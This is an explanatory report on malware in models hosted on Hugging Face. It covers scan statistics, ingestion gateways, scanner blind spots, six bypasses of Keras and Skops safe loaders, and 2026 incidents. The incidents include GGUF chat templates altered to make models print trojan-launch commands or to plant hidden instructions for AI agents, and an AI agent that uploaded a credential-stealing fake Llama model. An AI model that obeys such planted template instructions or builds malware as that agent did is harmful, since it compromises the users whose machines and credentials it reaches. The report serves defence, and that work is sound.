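A count from November 2026 is far lower because the scan behind it looked for something else. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reported that the security project Malspark scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories and found five malicious models. All five were in GGUF, a format popular for running language models on a personal computer. Two hid a Windows program after the model's data, and three carried hidden instructions for AI agents. Hugging Face had disabled all five by 29 November, according to *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (Cornelißen, 2026).

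Malspark examined 572,184 chat templates and looked for data hidden at the end of model files. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) explains that chat templates are small programs that arrange a conversation before the model reads it. MalHug could not have found the five models because Zhao and colleagues had classed GGUF as safe from code injection and left it out. The five models are not evidence that JFrog's 495 is wrong, since a dangerous function call in a pickle file is neither a chat template nor hidden data.

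The "2400+ victims" in Düzgün's title are 2,428 downloads, and Düzgün acknowledges that fewer people may have been affected. ThreatRoundup notes that loading the files did nothing unless the user also pasted in a command that the model printed or let an AI agent run commands.

The rates in the table below differ by a factor of more than a thousand. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reports 226,310 GGUF repositories. The table uses that number as the denominator for Malspark, because dividing by the whole Hub would make the rate look even lower.

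| Count | What it includes | Result | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protect AI, January 2024 | models with functions that can run code | 3,354 of over 400,000 models | about 1 in 120 |
| Protect AI, April 2025 | models with any "unsafe/suspicious" issue | 51,700 in 1.41 million repositories | about 1 in 27 |
| Zhao and colleagues, 2024 | harmful code in pickle and Keras models, with some proofs of concept | 91 of 705,991 models | about 1 in 7,800 |
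| JFrog, May 2026 | models with live payloads | 495, against 1.4 million new models in 2025 | about 1 in 2,800 or lower |
| Düzgün, November 2026 | hidden instructions or programs in GGUF models | 5 of 226,310 GGUF repositories | about 1 in 45,000 |

JFrog's rate assumes that all 495 models were uploaded in 2025. If some were older, the rate would be lower.

A rate still doesn't measure danger, as JFrog argues with figures from npm, the main public library of JavaScript code. One campaign there published about 80,000 malicious packages that did no direct harm to users, while another used eight packages to leak 83,000 secrets. By the same reasoning, one malicious model with a million downloads would matter more than several hundred that nobody opens, so Protect AI's totals would be more useful with download figures.

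In May 2026, The Next Web's *The AI industry’s model and agent skill repositories are full of malware* repeated the April 2025 totals of 352,000 issues and 51,700 models, without giving their date, as evidence that the problem had "scaled". It also misreported 4.47 million model versions as "more than four million models", a mistake that Protect AI had encouraged with its own headline, "4M Models Scanned". Elsewhere, the article put the number of malicious models on the Hub in the hundreds, which is much closer to what JFrog had found.

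## The case for checking models before they enter an organisation

A scanner with gaps and false alarms can still be worth running if it runs in the right place. In the January 2024 article that reported its survey of the Hub, Protect AI argued that this place is ingestion, when an outside model first enters an organisation's systems.

The argument starts with employees, who can try to avoid pickle files if they know about them. But the company would need every employee to check every file, even when in a hurry to try a new model. Sometimes no safer file was available. Mistral 7B, one of the most popular open models of the time, was on the Hub only as a pickle for several months after its release.

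Staff may also never see the Hub's warnings. The Hub displays them on a web page, but engineers often download models with a line or two of Python. When Protect AI fetched and loaded a flagged model this way, no warning appeared. Datasets in which ClamAV had found a virus also downloaded without a warning.

Hugging Face labels files, but users who see a warning must still decide what to do about it. Protect AI concluded that companies need a control run by administrators. Its gateway, Guardian, blocks unwanted models before they reach staff and shows the security team each model's origin, creator and licence.

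Most of this argument doesn't depend on how good Protect AI's scanner is, because a gateway can enforce any rule, including a ban on pickle. Cybersecurity agencies in the US, the UK and Canada have also urged businesses to scan pre-trained models for harmful code, according to SecurityBrief's *JFrog & Hugging Face join forces to secure AI models*.

But a gateway checks only what passes through it, so the company also has to block direct downloads and deal with models that arrive by email. A gateway would also delay harmless models that the scanner flagged by mistake, which at ModelScan's false-alarm rate would be about 6% of them.

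Protect AI's ModelScan guide advises users to scan models not only at ingestion but also after training, in case an attack has compromised the new model, and before deployment, in case someone has altered it in storage.

### What the Hub's scanners do and don't stop

In October 2024 Protect AI and Hugging Face announced that Guardian would scan every model on the Hub, which then had more than a million. Hugging Face specifies that the scans cover files in public repositories. Each file's page shows Guardian's result next to those of the Hub's own checks, and visitors can look up the full report and an explanation of the threat in Insights DB.

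The partnership gave everyone Guardian's detection for free, but not its ability to block models. The Hub shows the verdict only as advice, on a page that a program downloading the model never opens.

Scan results can also come too late. *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (2026) describes a malicious pickle file found on 30 March 2026. It had been on the Hub for three days, with 108 downloads. Every scanner had either reported no issue or still had the file in its queue. A gateway could at least have withheld the model until the queued scans finished.

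Hugging Face has added two more outside scanners since 2024. JFrog's arrived in March 2025, and on 23 October 2025 VirusTotal (2025), a service that collects scan results from many antivirus products, announced that its results would also appear on the Hub. At the time, VirusTotal was adding support for picklescan and Protect AI's free scanner, ModelScan, to its own analysis, so some people may now benefit from ModelScan without installing it.

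*On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025), by Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues at the Politecnico di Milano, compared five model hubs and found that Hugging Face documented scanning but Kaggle Models, TensorFlow Hub, Keras Hub and PyTorch Hub did not. PyTorch Hub doesn't store the models itself. It fetches them from the code-sharing site GitHub and runs whatever loading code comes with them. Some of these hubs may scan without saying so, but a company can't count on it, so it has good reason to run its own check.

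It is unclear whether Guardian still scans the Hub as of December 2026. Digregorio and colleagues obtained verdicts from Guardian in 2025, and Insights DB has a February 2026 verdict on Google's Gemma model, but neither company seems to have confirmed the arrangement since.

Hugging Face may also soon have a new owner, who would decide what happens to the Hub's labels that companies rely on. Nvidia has agreed to buy it for $12.93 billion, Huang (2026) announced in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*. Huang promised to keep the platform open and said Nvidia could help improve its safety, but did not mention the scanners. Stan (2026) reported in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* that in October the US Justice Department was asking whether the deal would give Nvidia control of a key distribution point for AI. On 4 December, EconoTimes (2026) reported in *Nvidia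 Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* that the purchase still needed regulatory clearance.

### Files that cannot run code

The main alternative to scanning is to refuse files that can run code. A company that accepts only safetensors files, which contain no instructions, doesn't need a list of dangerous functions and gets no false alarms about `getattr`. It is also protected against pickle tricks that nobody has reported yet. Checking that a file is in safetensors format is far easier than deciding whether a program is harmful, and the format is free.

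PyTorch's weights-only loader offers similar protection for existing pickle files. It accepts little besides arrays of numbers, and it blocked every malicious model in the PickleBall study.

However, it also blocked more than a third of the harmless ones, and weights are only part of a model. The user also needs code that describes the layers and how they fit together. For a well-known design, this code is already in the user's library. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) explains that the model's author usually has to supply the code for a new design, because otherwise every user would have to rewrite it by hand. One example it gives is DeepSeek-R1, a well-known language model from China. Hugging Face's Transformers library runs the model author's code with all the user's permissions if the user turns on `trust_remote_code`.

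Siddiq and colleagues found around 45,000 repositories with custom code on five hubs. Hugging Face alone had about 2.1 million models, so a company that refused custom code would lose only a small share of them, including some it would badly want. Fewer models may need custom code than this count suggests, because it also includes repositories that merely contained files with certain names.

#### Six flaws in loaders that promised safety

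Some developers have tried to avoid this trade-off by saving the whole model, including its design, in a form that is safe to load. Keras does this with its .keras format and safe mode. Skops, a Hugging Face format for scikit-learn models, requires the user to approve any unfamiliar type of object before loading. Both store the design as JSON, a common text format for structured data.

Digregorio and colleagues found six ways past these protections, three in each library. One is CVE-2025-1550, the Keras flaw that Protect AI presented as a success for Guardian.

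The loader turns JSON text into Python objects, and the text can name an object that doesn't belong in a model. In CVE-2025-1550, Keras accepted a Python function that runs commands in place of a layer. The developers responded by restricting the loader to a short list of trusted modules, mostly Keras's own. The researchers then got around the fix by using a function inside Keras that turns safe mode off. The remaining Keras flaw was simple to exploit, because Keras ignored the safe mode setting without warning when a user loaded an older .h5 file.

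Two of the Skops flaws arose because the library checked one part of the description and used another. A user could approve what looked like a plain integer and get a dangerous function. The last flaw was in a tool that writes a model's documentation. If the file was not in the Skops format, the tool switched to ordinary pickle loading without warning.

The developers fixed all six. But Keras versions from 2023 were still getting more downloads than most newer ones, so many users probably didn't have the fixes. Google's security team told the researchers that it now "won't treat Keras safe_mode as a security boundary".

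The paper gives strong reasons not to trust a loader just because its developers call it safe. It is a much weaker argument against safetensors, which the researchers did not test. They also reported no way to bypass PyTorch's weights-only loading. All six flaws were in software that tries to rebuild a complete model from a file, which, if anything, favours formats that store less.

#### How the Hub's scanners handled the six flaws

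With Hugging Face's permission, Digregorio and colleagues uploaded an attack for each flaw to the Hub, several weeks after the flaws became public. They also uploaded Keras models with a harmless Lambda layer, a harmful one or none. Every harmful file opened a command line. ClamAV found no issue with any of them. The table gives the verdicts of the two specialist scanners and the Hub's final label, which is the most severe verdict from any scanner.

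| Uploaded file | Guardian | JFrog | Hub's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keras, function posing as a layer (CVE-2025-1550) | Unsafe | No issue | Unsafe |
| Keras, safe mode turned off from inside | Suspicious | stuck in queue | none |
| Keras .h5, harmful Lambda layer | no result | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Skops, unchecked attribute | No issue | not a model | Safe |
| Skops, misleading module name | No issue | not a model | Safe |
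| Skops, switch to pickle loading | Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| .keras, harmful Lambda layer | No issue | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Keras, harmless Lambda layer (both formats) | Suspicious | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Keras, no Lambda layer (both formats) | No issue | No issue | Safe |

Guardian did well on CVE-2025-1550, which JFrog's scanner missed. It did poorly on Lambda layers, flagging a harmless layer as suspicious and finding no issue with a .keras model whose layer opened a command line. JFrog's scanner caught that model but flagged the harmless layer as unsafe, even though JFrog had criticised other scanners for this kind of false alarm. Using several scanners helped, since together they flagged four of the six attacks.

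The two "Safe" labels on harmful Skops files are the most worrying result. Neither specialist scanner supported the format, and Guardian reported "No issue" instead of reporting that. A company that builds its own gateway should fail any file its scanner cannot read. The test is too small to give a detection rate, but it used unmodified attacks, and real attackers can disguise their files.

Digregorio and colleagues also surveyed 53 people who had loaded or shared models. They showed them Keras code with safe mode off and on, and PyTorch code with weights-only loading off and on, and asked how comfortable they would feel running each:

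| Setting | Average comfort, off → on (out of 10) | Worried about code execution, off → on |
|---|---|---|
| Keras safe mode | 4.5 → 7.8 | 44 → 8 people |
| PyTorch weights-only loading | 5.9 → 7.0 | 28 → 13 people |

The setting with the reassuring name had the larger effect, although it was the one the researchers had broken. Of the 53 respondents, 39 said they would feel more comfortable loading models from a hub such as Hugging Face, which has scanners. The sample is small and came from social media and personal contacts, so the exact figures don't mean much. Still, the survey supports Protect AI's view that a company can't leave the decision to each user. It also suggests that scanners may make users less careful, which is a problem when a scanner's label is wrong.

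### How scanning would have done against three attacks in 2026

#### A fake OpenAI model

In May 2026, a Hugging Face repository called Open-OSS/privacy-filter contained a description copied from OpenAI's Privacy Filter model and instructions to run a script. On Windows, the script installed a program that stole passwords, browser data and cryptocurrency wallets. The security firm HiddenLayer reported the repository to Hugging Face, which removed it.

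According to HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026), the repository topped the Hub's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads in under 18 hours. That figure was almost certainly inflated. Of the 667 accounts that liked the repository, 657 had names that followed an automatic pattern. The Hacker News (2026) also considered the numbers suspect.

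Scanning the model's weights or storing them as safetensors would not have stopped this attack, because the harmful code was in a script beside them. A scanner that reads Python scripts might have flagged the script for disguising the address it contacted. HiddenLayer found a nearly identical script in six repositories that another account had uploaded on 24 April. If someone had reported those repositories in April, a scanner could have recognised the script in May. The simplest defence would have been a gateway that accepts models only from approved publishers, because the attacker's account was not OpenAI's.

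#### Models with custom code

On 24 November 2026 JFrog reported that an AI agent built for attacking computer systems had uploaded a fake Llama model designed to steal credentials. The person directing the agent is unknown. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) recounts that the agent tested the model on its own machine and so sent its own secrets, including a database password, to the Hub. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories that day, and JFrog found no real victims.

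The fake Llama model had harmful code in two pickle files and in the custom Python files that Transformers runs when a user trusts remote code. A pickle scanner could have found the harmful code in the pickle files, and PyTorch 2.6 or later refuses to load those files by default. Neither defence covers the custom Python files, which run before PyTorch reads any weights.

Five hours later the same account published a second model that had custom code and no weights. The Hub, which had no pickle to scan, showed no warning. A company would have needed to check the Python files, by hand or with a different scanner, or to forbid its staff from trusting remote code.

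#### Models that changed after upload

The last case is the two GGUF models in Düzgün's report that carried a Windows trojan. An account called Mir2k uploaded them on 22 and 24 November, according to Faisal. Both files contained the trojan from the start, but their chat templates were clean until 26 November, when the account replaced them with templates that made the model print a command for starting the trojan. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT Inside the Model* (2026) reports that antivirus and pickle scanners did not flag the live files.

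A scanner that checks for extra data at the end of a GGUF file could have found the trojan from the first day, while one that checks only templates would have passed both models until 26 November.

Suppose a company had checked the templates on 25 November and approved one of the models. An engineer who downloaded it by name two days later would have received a file that nobody at the company had checked. Approval therefore has to apply to one exact version. The Hub gives every change to a repository its own identifier, which an engineer can use to download that version. A company can also keep the approved file on its own server and record its hash, a short fingerprint that changes whenever the file does.

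Hashes also help find copies of malicious files on other sites. On 29 November, after Hugging Face had disabled all five models in Düzgün's report, Cornelißen found one still available on Ollama, another site for sharing models, where its page showed 173 downloads. The copy's hash matched that of the malicious file.

Pinning the version would also have preserved any mistake in the approval. The company that approved a model on 25 November would have kept a file with a dormant trojan on its server even after Hugging Face took it down. The company would have to rescan its stored models whenever its scanner improved, which is another reason to follow ModelScan's advice to scan again before deployment.

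A gateway that simply refused everything uploaded or changed within the past month would have done better here than most scanners. It would have kept out the fake Privacy Filter, both of the agent's credential-stealing models and both of Mir2k's trojans, because Hugging Face took all of them down within days. But the company would always be a month behind on new models, and the rule works only if other people try them first.
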